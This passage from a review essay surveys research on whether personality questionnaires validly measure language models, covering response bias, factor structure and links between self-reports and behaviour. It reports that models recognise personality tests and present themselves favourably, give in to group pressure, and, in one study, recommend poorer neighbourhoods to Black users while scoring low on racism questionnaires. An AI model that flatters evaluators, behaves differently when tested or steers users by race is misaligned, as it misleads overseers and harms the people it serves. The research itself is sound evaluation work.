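The factor analyses undermined both readings. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so its answers could not be analyzed. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait scale had too little in common for any factor to explain them. On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-factor model fitted the human data only moderately (CFI = .75). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it produced impossible correlations greater than 1, and for GPT-4 the calculation did not reach a solution.

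The researchers then looked for what factors the answers did contain. In people, the items mostly grouped by trait. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, whatever trait they were supposed to measure. To check whether mixing temperatures had caused this, the researchers collected another 401 sets of answers from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures, but they still found no sensible structure.

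This is good evidence that the average scores don't mean what they would mean for people. Peereboom and colleagues also suggest that the traits may not exist in language models at all, but the evidence for that is much weaker. GPT-4 gave all its answers with the same prompt. If it is more like an individual with a stable character than like a population, we would expect its repeated answers to vary mainly by chance and to show no personality factors.

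Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on treating a model as a population. They reply that even if a model is an individual, honesty and the dark traits should correlate negatively across its answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo they correlated positively, at about .40. But the negative correlation in people means that honest people tend to be less cruel than dishonest ones. By Borsboom and colleagues' argument, we can't infer from it how one individual's answers should vary from run to run. If that individual gives higher ratings overall in some runs than in others, the correlation could easily be positive.

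### A comparison of 244 models

A factor analysis that counts each model as one subject doesn't require treating a model as a population, but it needs many models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories were suitable for describing language models. The original items, written for people, lacked sufficient content validity, but items adapted for language models could achieve it. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

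The test still performed poorly with the better items. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, so knowing which model had answered barely helped predict the score. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92.

A 3% share doesn't prove that the models are identical. If the remaining 97% were independent error from run to run, a single score would have a reliability of .03, but the average of 100 scores would have a reliability of

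(100 × .03) / (1 + 99 × .03) = .76.

Repetition could then distinguish the models, though the differences between them would still be small compared with the variation within each one. Repetition wouldn't reduce errors that stay the same in every run, such as a model's reaction to the wording of an item.

The merging of traits is stronger evidence against a human structure, because the Big Five traits are supposed to be largely separate. Training may be one cause. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that alignment training shifted scores towards socially desirable traits. If some models received more of this training than others, they would tend to score higher on several desirable traits at once.

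But mixing base and tuned models wouldn't be enough to explain correlations this high. Suppose that half of the models are base models and half are tuned, that two traits are unrelated within each half, and that the tuned models score d standard deviations higher on both. The correlation across all the models would be

r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

A large difference of 2 standard deviations between kinds of models gives a correlation of only .50. A correlation of .92 would require a difference of nearly 7 standard deviations, so the traits are probably also correlated among models of the same kind.

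The number of families also matters. The 244 models come from 49 families, with about five models in each. If models from the same family had a correlation of .50, the design effect would be about 3, and the 244 models would provide about as much information as 82 independent ones. That is still a far larger sample than in most research of this kind, and Zierahn and colleagues can reasonably conclude that Big Five scores in models don't measure an equivalent of human personality. Like any comparison between models, their study doesn't settle whether a particular model has stable dispositions of its own.

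### Personas, sample size and newer models

Personas can make the answers look much more human by supplying the variation that the analysis needs. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), 11 models that answered as personas had average alphas of .79 to .86 for the Big Five, about the same as people. When the researchers varied the models' parameter settings instead, GPT-4o Mini gave almost the same answer to each item every time, and its alphas were near zero.

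Richer personas also improve the match with people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about real people, including their earlier survey answers, and asked them to answer as those people. They then built networks linking items whose answers go together, instead of running a factor analysis, and checked whether the items formed the same clusters in people and in their simulated twins.

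Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five Big Five clusters whatever information it received, so it passed the configural test. Other models passed it only with some kinds of information. No model in this comparison passed the metric test with any kind of information. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings in twins and in people, and the loadings were often stronger in the twins. A twin's answers seem to follow its traits more closely than a real person's do. Researchers could use such twins to study which items belong together, but they might overestimate how strongly those items are related.

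Zhang and Ma used newer models and much richer personas than Sühr and colleagues, so we can't tell from comparing the two studies which change contributed more to the improvement. A newer model isn't enough on its own, because Qwen 3.5 Plus passed the configural test in only one condition. With a second questionnaire, the comparison between people and models was harder to interpret because even the human answers didn't form five clean clusters.

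A structural match can also be partly an artefact of the statistics. Researchers often compare factors using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings have the same pattern. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 37 models answered questionnaires about work performance and work engagement. The coefficient overstated the match with people because the researchers had to search for the best pairing of factors, and such a search finds some resemblance even in unrelated data. They recommend repeating the search on shuffled data to see how much of the match comes from chance.

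The answers in that study also varied only about half as much as people's, yet alpha was higher than in people in 79% of the comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of answers, but a narrower range alone usually lowers alpha because it leaves less real variation to detect. Their other explanation fits better: a model takes a persona as generally positive or negative and applies that impression to every item, including items that people treat as separate.

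Models can differ in consistent ways without fitting the human structure. Juan Manuel Contreras based the items in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* on things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras weighted the runs so that each model counted as one subject, and found five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same factors appeared in both halves of the runs and in the models' average answers. None correlated reliably with a Big Five trait, though with 25 models only a strong correlation would have been detectable.

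Contreras also repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer's models each time. At least 90% of the items stayed with their original factor. But the verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models, and its congruence with the original fell to .61 without them. This dependence may reflect how OpenAI trains its models, and the factor would need testing on a wider range of developers before anyone used it to describe language models in general.

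## Telling a trait apart from a habit of answering

A habit of answering can make items correlate as easily as a trait can. If some models tend to choose high numbers and others low ones, their answers to all the items will rise and fall together, whatever the items are about. Sühr and colleagues saw signs of such a habit when models agreed with opposite statements. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) works out how much of the difference between models this habit explains. It compares 56 models with 20,993 people who had taken a 300-item Big Five inventory and 1,507 who had taken a battery of tests on risk-taking.

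### Forward and reverse items

An item is forward-keyed if agreement indicates a high level of the trait, and reverse-keyed if agreement indicates a low level. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic person agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while someone who picks high ratings regardless of content agrees with both.

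The same idea works for choices. Suppose a test offers pairs of lotteries, and the riskier one is sometimes option A and sometimes option B. A respondent who likes risk will switch letters to choose the riskier lottery, but one who favours the letter B will choose B every time.

Meyer and colleagues describe the answer to one item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The response bias b is positive for someone who leans towards high numbers and negative for someone who leans towards low ones, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Over many items ε averages out, which leaves

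forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b.

The bias raises both means, while the trait raises one and lowers the other. Half the difference between the means therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

b = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m.

If a respondent has a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint m is 3, the trait is 3 + 0.6 / 2 = 3.3 and the bias is 7.8 / 2 − 3 = 0.9. This respondent is only slightly neurotic but leans strongly towards high numbers. A researcher who used only the forward items would report a neuroticism score of 4.2. One who used only the reverse items would reverse the scores and report 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, which would make the same respondent look calm.

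To compare many respondents, we can look at how the two means vary together. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the forward and reverse means is

σ²(b) − σ²(θ),

the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. With enough items, each mean has a variance of about σ²(θ) + σ²(b). Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation ρ between the two means, and rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

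σ²(b) / (σ²(θ) + σ²(b)) = (1 + ρ) / 2.

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and a correlation of +1 means that they differ only in bias.

### What separates one model from another

The table shows the correlations between forward and reverse means for the Big Five.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without 5 models that always gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
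| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

For neuroticism, the correlation of +.68 in models gives a bias share of (1 + .68) / 2 = 84%, and the correlation of −.82 in people gives (1 − .82) / 2 = 9%. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% between people. Leaving out the five models that gave every item the same number lowers the models' shares only to about 78–87%.

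Language models often misread negations, and many reverse items contain one ("I don't..."). But when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse items without negation, the correlations changed by no more than .08.

Model size made little difference among the 46 open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Larger ones were slightly less biased, but the relation was not significant for any trait. The 10 proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large for openness and extraversion.

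Meyer and colleagues also compare each model with the human average, which makes even the proprietary models look clearly worse than people. This comparison is less fair because, in the average, some people's lean towards high numbers cancels out other people's lean towards low ones. The median person's own bias is a better standard, and by that standard some of the proprietary models' scores are not unusual.

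### Why consistent answers can mislead

Bias also inflates internal consistency, the usual evidence that items measure one thing. Meyer and colleagues looked at 29 scales and tasks, some with no reverse items and some with half of their items reversed. Across these tests, the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse items rose, and this relation was much stronger in models (r = −.95) than in people (r = −.41).

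The equation shows why. Once the reverse items have been rescored, two items with the same key share both the trait and the bias, but in a pair with opposite keys the bias pulls the answers apart. In a long test where a proportion p of the items is reversed, the average covariance between items is about

σ²(θ) + (1 − 2p)² · σ²(b).

Suppose each item has a variance of 1, with the trait contributing 0.1 and the bias 0.5. The average correlation between items is then .60 with no reverse items, .23 with a quarter reversed and .10 with half reversed. The models' real results were similar. On tests with few or no reverse items, the average correlation was .61 and Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96, which psychologists would usually consider good or excellent. On balanced tests, the correlation was close to zero.

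The behavioural tasks followed the same pattern, so replacing questionnaires with choices doesn't remove the problem. Alpha fell to −.52 on one task. A negative value is possible because a balanced test has more pairs of items with opposite keys than with the same key.

The figure of −.95 comes from comparing 29 tests that also differ in what they measure. Several are subscales of one questionnaire, so the evidence is weaker than 29 independent tests would provide. But the relation held in all ten versions of the procedure, ranging from −.83 to −.95. The versions varied the order of the options, whether earlier items stayed in the conversation, and whether the researchers used written answers or the probabilities of the options.

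### A large bias or a small trait difference?

The bias share is a ratio, so a value as high as 84% can come from a strong bias or from models hardly differing in the trait. Suppose the trait has a variance of 0.36 among people and the bias a variance of 0.04, which makes the bias share 10%. A group of models with the same bias variance but a trait variance of only 0.01 would have a bias share of 80%, even though the models would be no more biased than people.

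Both explanations seem to apply. The open-weight models lean further towards one end of the scale than people do, and the trait estimates for all the models vary less than people's and cluster near the midpoint.

This clustering counts against the explanation that the models share a strong personality. If they were all very agreeable, their estimates would cluster near the top of the agreeableness scale. But an estimate at the midpoint doesn't show that a model is moderately agreeable, because a model that ignores the content of the items also gets one. For example, if a model answers 4 to every item, its forward and reverse means are equal, so the formula gives a trait of exactly 3 and a bias of 1.

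Avoiding extreme answers would also pull estimates towards the middle. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) examined models as stand-ins for survey respondents. People chose the ends of the scale in 27% of their answers, while GPT-5.4 Mini did so in only 2.4%. Meyer and colleagues' equation has no separate term for this habit.

The leading models may come closer to sharing a personality. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports relatively high scores for helpfulness to others, self-regulation and stability across the models it covers. It also reports that a model could be identified from its answers. A stable bias could make a model as recognisable as a stable trait could, so identifiability alone doesn't show which one the answers reflect.

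### One question at a time, at temperature 0

The way Meyer and colleagues asked the questions may have contributed to the clustering. In their main condition, they presented each item in a new conversation. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that GPT-4 scored 2.87 for neuroticism and 3.25 for conscientiousness when given one question at a time. With 20 questions in each prompt, it scored 2.02 and 4.20.

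GPT-4 looks average or distinctly well adjusted depending on how many questions it is asked at once. Going from one question at a time to ten moved its scores by 0.71 points on average, but moved Llama 2's by only 0.12. Asking several questions together could therefore increase the differences between models' trait scores, but some of those differences would reflect how strongly each model reacts to a personality test.

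Meyer and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, which can turn a slight preference for one option into a constant answer. They think the effects are too large for sampling to change much. The versions that used option probabilities partly support this view, since they show that the relation between keying and consistency is robust. They don't show that the bias shares would stay at 81–90% with sampled answers.

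Meyer and colleagues tested the models without personas, because they consider default behaviour most relevant to how people use chatbots. Their results therefore don't measure how much bias remains when a model plays a described person. *Probable but Not Valid* partly addresses this question. It found that the median text-generating model leaned towards agreement by only 0.21 human standard deviations more than people did, but that every model distinguished forward from reverse wording less sharply than people did.

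### Wanting to look good and wanting to agree

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Unlike the bias in the equation, it depends on what an item says. Suppose a respondent with a neuroticism of 3 and no response bias shifts every answer by 0.8 points in the flattering direction. The forward mean falls to 2.2 and the reverse mean rises to 3.8. The formula then gives a trait of 2.2 and a bias of 0. The whole shift is included in the trait estimate, so a balanced questionnaire can't remove it.

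The flattering shift that Salecha and colleagues found seems to depend on the model recognising the test. Given five random questions from a personality survey, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect on its scores as asking five questions together. Reverse-keying every item roughly halved the shift, so a habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation.

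Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried another remedy. They gave nine models 50 personas and told them to answer either honestly or in a way that would make a very good impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction significantly shifted all five traits in all nine models, 45 shifts in total. When they instead paired statements that were about equally flattering and asked which was more accurate, only 4 of the 45 shifts were still significant.

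The paired format recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less well, though it also collected half as many answers. Okada and colleagues measured how far models can distort a persona's answers on request. That measurement doesn't show how much a default model skews its own answers favorably without being asked.

Sycophancy requires a user whose opinion the model can echo, and a bare questionnaire item doesn't supply one. A general tendency to please might still make models answer yes to everything. Meyer and colleagues argue against this because some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones. They tested only post-trained models, so they can't say whether the lean existed before post-training.

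Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found no general habit of agreeing. Five models classified legal texts, either by choosing between two labels or by answering yes-or-no questions such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" In English, the yes-or-no form made all five reject the suggested label more often. The models also seemed to answer "no" often when the question was "Do you disagree...?", so Braun concludes that they lean towards the word "no" whatever it means.

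The counts don't support that conclusion. Answering "no" to the disagreement question means accepting the suggested label. GPT-4o chose that label 2,129 times when it saw both options, but answered "no" only 1,476 times when asked if it disagreed. The other four models showed the same drop. The models tended to reject whatever label the question suggested, even when this required a "yes". This is a reaction to the suggestion rather than a preference for one word, so it differs from the bias in Meyer and colleagues' equation.

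### Is the questionnaire or the model at fault?

A model could look biased because the items don't suit it. Suppose a model denies having any inner life and answers 1 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The formula gives a trait score of 3 and a bias score of −2, the strongest possible lean towards low numbers. Yet both answers may be responses to the content of the statements, since each implies an inner life.

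Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, provide evidence that models differ in this way. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores. Models at one end were more willing to endorse statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other experiences. Social desirability also mattered, since models at the other end tended to endorse flattering items more.

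When Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human, the models' answers became more alike on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. This fits the idea that the earlier differences were in whether a model claims to have such experiences. But that explanation is incomplete, because six properties of the items, including inner life and social desirability, together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component.

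Researchers could offer "not applicable" as an answer and analyse it separately, as in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures*. A model that denies having experiences could then choose that answer instead of a low rating.

Better items might help too. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras wrote statements about what chatbots do, about half of them reverse-keyed. The remaining differences between forward and reverse items within each factor were at most 0.22 points. This looks much better, but Contreras kept only the 100 of 240 statements that fitted the factors well, and the boldness and verbosity scales retained few reverse items. The models and temperature also differed from Meyer and colleagues', so we can't attribute the improvement to the wording alone.

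Unsuitable wording doesn't explain inconsistency as easily in lottery tasks, which don't ask a model to claim a feeling or a social life. Yet answers to balanced lottery tasks were no more consistent than answers to balanced questionnaires. The tasks may still be unsuitable, perhaps because imaginary money gives a model no reason to prefer one option. Bias was also larger on the risk tests than on the personality inventory. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests, so familiarity might help a model answer coherently without giving it a personality.

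A useful experiment would reverse the response scale for half of the items without changing their wording. This would cancel out a preference for one end of the scale, but not a refusal to claim any experience. Meyer and colleagues propose it as an easy way to separate bias from trait. It could also show how much of what they call bias is a reaction to the items.

### Differences over 107,083 words

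Models can differ in stable ways that a Big Five score would miss. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had 10 open-weight models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, moral or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times per scale at temperature 1, giving about 74.9 million ratings.

They split each rating into an overall average, a word effect that all models share, a bias that raises or lowers all of one model's ratings, an idiosyncrasy specific to that model and word, and random variation. Suppose the average rating for excitement is 4, "thunder" gets 2 points more than the average word, and one model rates everything 0.5 points lower. We would then expect that model to give "thunder" 5.5. If it gives 6.5 on average, its idiosyncrasy for that word is +1.

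Shared word effects accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Idiosyncrasy's share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. In simulated data without idiosyncrasy, the same analysis never attributed more than 0.033% to it.

A model's idiosyncrasies on different scales were also related. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's idiosyncrasies on one scale from its idiosyncrasies on the other 13, then repeated the prediction with other models' idiosyncrasies. The model's own data explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance, which makes it unlikely that the differences are unrelated quirks of each scale.

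These results are compatible with Meyer and colleagues' because the two methods classify the same responses differently. A model that always overrates "thunder" would add to ε in Meyer and colleagues' equation, where it looks like noise. A model that really did find everything more exciting would count as biased in the word study, because the models rated excitement with a single question that had no reversed version. Machine individuality is therefore a stable pattern of reactions to particular words rather than a higher or lower level of a trait.

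The five repetitions used the same prompt, so they show that the pattern persists under random sampling but not whether it holds when the prompt is reworded. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether a model's word ratings are related to its behavior outside the rating task.

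## Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does

People care about personality scores mainly because they help predict what someone will do outside the test. Predicting behavior is also the hardest check for a construct to pass when it is applied to language models. A response bias or a familiar link between phrases can make a model's scores on two questionnaires agree, but it is much less likely to make those scores agree with the reference letters the model writes or the risks it takes in a card game.

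A person rating the statement "I am usually cautious" can recall how they have acted in the past. A language model in a new conversation normally has no record of its earlier ones, so its rating has to come from what it learned in training. That might include accurate information about how it behaves, or only a description of how an AI assistant is supposed to behave.

If the Assistant is a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, its self-description is text about that character. The description could still be accurate, as a novelist's notes can correctly describe what a character will do in the next chapter. But novelists don't always follow their notes, so researchers have to compare the description with the model's behaviour.

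### Personalities assigned in the prompt

The most favourable results come from Serapio-García and colleagues (first presented in 2023, published in a journal in 2025). In their first experiment, the short biographies behind the 1,250 sets of answers said little about personality (for example, "I like to remodel homes"), so a model had to guess how such a person would answer. The table shows how well two Big Five questionnaires agreed for some of the 18 models.

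| Model | Average correlation for the same trait | Average margin over correlations with other traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, base | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B, tuned to follow instructions | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B, tuned to follow instructions | .90 | .51 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |

The base models failed completely. Tuning improved the results, as we would expect if the correlations depend on a model's ability to follow the instruction to answer as a described person. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the two questionnaires agreed well, but its margin was below the required .40, so its scores for different traits were not distinct enough.

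The researchers also gave the models 11 questionnaires on related matters such as aggression, mood and creativity. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity, in line with research on people. Because comparing one questionnaire with another could inflate the agreement, they also looked at text the models wrote.

In this experiment, each prompt described a personality. The researchers combined 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "anxious", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set one trait at a time to one of nine levels. With five traits and 50 biographies, this gave 2,250 profiles. Four models filled in a questionnaire and wrote social media posts for each profile, and separate software estimated personality from the posts. The questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at .67 on average, compared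 with .38 in earlier research on people.

The prompt is an obvious explanation for this agreement. A model told to be extremely anxious will give high ratings to anxious statements and also write anxious posts. The prompted level correlated at least .80 with questionnaire scores in nearly all the models, and about .77 on average with the estimates from the posts. If only the prompt connected the scores with the posts, we would expect a correlation of about .80 × .77 = .62 between them, or .69 if the first figure were .90. The observed correlation of .67 lies between these values. This comparison is rough, because the correlations with the prompted level are rank correlations and cover fewer profiles. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a further trait in the model affects both the scores and the posts.

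The assigned trait levels ranged from extremely low to extremely high, and such a wide range raises correlations. The correlation of .67 therefore doesn't mean that questionnaires work better for models than for people.

The experiment does show that a questionnaire can check whether a personality prompt has worked, at least for single posts. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) uses a questionnaire this way in simulations of social networks, but warns that a persona that passes may not last through a long interaction.

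### Default models and everyday tasks

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jana Jung and three colleagues gave 17 models without personas three established questionnaires and an everyday task matched to each questionnaire.

| Construct | Questionnaire | Task and score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 statements) | Write reference letters for "Kelly" and "Joseph"; the score is higher if the wording follows gender stereotypes |
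| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 questions) | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users; the score is higher if white users get more prosperous ones |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items) | Give advice on 227 dilemmas; the score is the share of advice that supports a value such as fairness or respect for authority |

Reliability was moderate. Replacing the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark left at least 80% of each model's answers to the sexism questionnaire unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options left 91% unchanged for Qwen 2.5 14B but only 19% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

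Jung and colleagues found that the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, and those that put more weight on authority scored higher on "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Taken alone, these correlations would suggest that the tests are fairly valid, but similar training could also produce them by teaching a model to reject all kinds of prejudiced statements. Response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found accounted for most of the differences between models' Big Five scores, could also contribute.

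The comparison with behaviour covered 16 models and left out a 17th that couldn't follow the task instructions. The correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were all negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were moderately to strongly negative, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worst in the tasks.

To test for racism, the researchers scored each neighbourhood by adding up seven standardised indicators, such as income and unemployment. The neighbourhoods Qwen 2.5 7B recommended to white users scored 0.86 points higher than those it recommended to Black users. The gap for the 72-billion-parameter version was 3.21 points, or an average of nearly half a standard deviation per indicator.

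Larger models within a family tended to have bigger gaps and lower racism scores on the questionnaire. Knowledge may explain part of this. A model has to know something about Chicago's neighbourhoods to steer people towards different ones by race, and Gemma 3 1B had a gap of only 0.01. If larger models both know more about cities and have learned better which opinions to reject, size alone could produce a negative correlation between the gaps and the racism scores. The questionnaire would still be a bad guide for someone choosing a model, since the models with the lowest racism scores would tend to be the ones that send Black users to poorer areas.

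The sexism result is less secure because of how the researchers scored the letters. They counted words in five categories and calculated how much more often each appeared in letters for the gender that fits the stereotype. The published list of "communal" words, which are stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his".

Suppose a model writes two 300-word letters that are identical except for their pronouns. The man's letter has 12 uses of "his" and three of "him", and the woman's has "her" in all 15 places. Each letter also has 10 other communal words. Because "her" and "him" count as communal but "his" doesn't, the woman's letter has 25 communal words and the man's has 13, for an odds ratio of about 2.0. Averaging this with four unbiased categories gives a sexism score of 1.2, although a score of 1 is supposed to mean no bias. The models' scores ranged only from 1.42 to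 1.75, so some of the differences between them could come from how often they use pronouns.

For morality, the small number of models matters most. With 16 models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −.50 and .50.

Jung and colleagues suggest that questions such as whether women are "too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. *The Personality Trap* (2026) raises the related concern that models may treat a questionnaire as an evaluation and try to present themselves well. In either case, the score would reflect how a model answers direct questions about prejudice, which is a poor basis for predicting how it writes letters.

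### How much of the disagreement is about design

Serapio-García and colleagues compared different personalities played by the same model, while Jung and colleagues compared different models that had not been given a personality to play, so both results can be true. Suppose a model scores 4.8 for agreeableness and writes kind posts when told to be agreeable, but scores 1.5 and writes rude posts when told not to be. Its questionnaire answers and its posts both follow the prompt, but this doesn't show whether it is kinder by default than another model.

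Jung and colleagues avoided personas because the results could depend on which ones a researcher chooses. Their design is therefore better suited to comparing chatbots in the form companies release them. Someone who wants a chatbot to play a rude customer in a training exercise would learn more from the persona experiments.

Separating the designs doesn't remove all of the disagreement. Zou and colleagues studied chatbots with designed personalities and found that the chatbots' self-reports differed from the personalities people perceived in conversation. So assigning a personality isn't enough to make a questionnaire agree with behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment tested an easier case, because each post was a single piece of writing produced directly after a list of adjectives. In a conversation, the user's messages also affect what the chatbot writes.

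### When self-reports and behaviour agree

Questionnaires might fail to predict behaviour because they are too general. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested 12 open models with the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire, and found coherent personality profiles that didn't predict the models' choices in behavioural tasks. But even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above .20 with one specific behaviour.

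*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, compares the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. This theory explains a person's actions by their intentions, attitudes, sense of control and perception of what others expect. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", and an intention item "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

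The 11 models then played the card game and did three other tasks, which tested whether a model gave in to group pressure (sycophancy), whether its stated confidence was well calibrated (honesty), and whether it sorted words according to stereotypes (implicit bias). To get varied answers without personas, the researchers changed the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and used two versions of the questionnaire that described opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. This gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour for each model on each task.

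Big Five scores did not predict behavior. Only 3 of the 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of the three were in the wrong direction. The specific questions predicted behavior much better, but the results depended on whether the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour between the two |
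|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The last column helps explain why sycophancy became unpredictable. The models' self-reports about sycophancy were fairly consistent between the two set-ups, with a correlation of .59, but their behaviour was not consistent at all. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire itself changed the behaviour. When a model rates a policy, it tends to adopt that policy for the rest of the conversation. The questionnaire then works like an instruction, so agreement between the model's answers and its behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody has asked it about sycophancy.

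Implicit bias was very stable, probably because it comes from training. Self-reports predicted it inversely, in that a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. The researchers had expected this, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern, but a developer who took the self-report at face value would still draw the wrong conclusion.

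Kocielnik and colleagues found an average correlation of .40 between self-reports and behavior in the same conversation, across the three tasks other than implicit bias. They describe this as reaching the human level. But the human figure reflects differences between people, while theirs reflects differences between settings of one model, so the two could match even if self-reports were useless for telling one model from another.

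Individual models also differed widely from the averages. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 within one conversation to −.14 in separate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −.53 even within one conversation.

Adding personas didn't help. The 30 character descriptions made self-reports more consistent between conversations for three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, but behaviour didn't change to match, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38. The descriptions gave details such as background and occupation, whereas Serapio-García and colleagues' prompts directly stated how strong a trait should be. A model can give a nurse or a banker distinctive questionnaire answers without any instructions about how that person plays a card game.

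A self-report is therefore most likely to predict behaviour when it asks about that specific behaviour and the behaviour either follows in the same conversation or is stable across conversations. Chatbot users rarely give the chatbot a questionnaire first, so a developer who wants to predict ordinary use should collect the self-report and test the behaviour in separate conversations.

### The case for tests made for AI

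Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue against adapting human tests for AI in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compare giving a model a personality test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but no one would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot is dead.

Psychologists choose a test's items and decide how to score them using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, so the items and scoring may not work for models. The human construct may not apply to models either, and some traits may matter only for models.

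This supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the title. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality, whereas a robot arm plainly has no pulse. They object to interpreting models' scores on human tests without validating the tests again for models. If a human test passed that validation, their argument would give no reason to stop using it.

They also criticise studies that could hardly have failed. Average human scores on a Big Five test lie between about 2.9 and 3.7 out of 5, so a model that answers almost at random can look human. If its scores differ from the human average, a researcher can still say it has a different personality. Comparing the scores with the model's behaviour makes a claim about its personality much easier to disprove.

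A new test for AI would need a population too, and it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many of these are versions of a few pre-trained ones. New models also appear so quickly that a test could be out of date soon after its developers finish calibrating it. But researchers can experiment on models in ways they can't on people, for example by changing the training data and giving the same test again.

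### A questionnaire about what chatbots do

The questionnaire in Contreras's *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* is a good test of whether human constructs cause the failures. If self-reports failed mainly because the questions were written for people, answers to its items about chatbots should have predicted behaviour much better.

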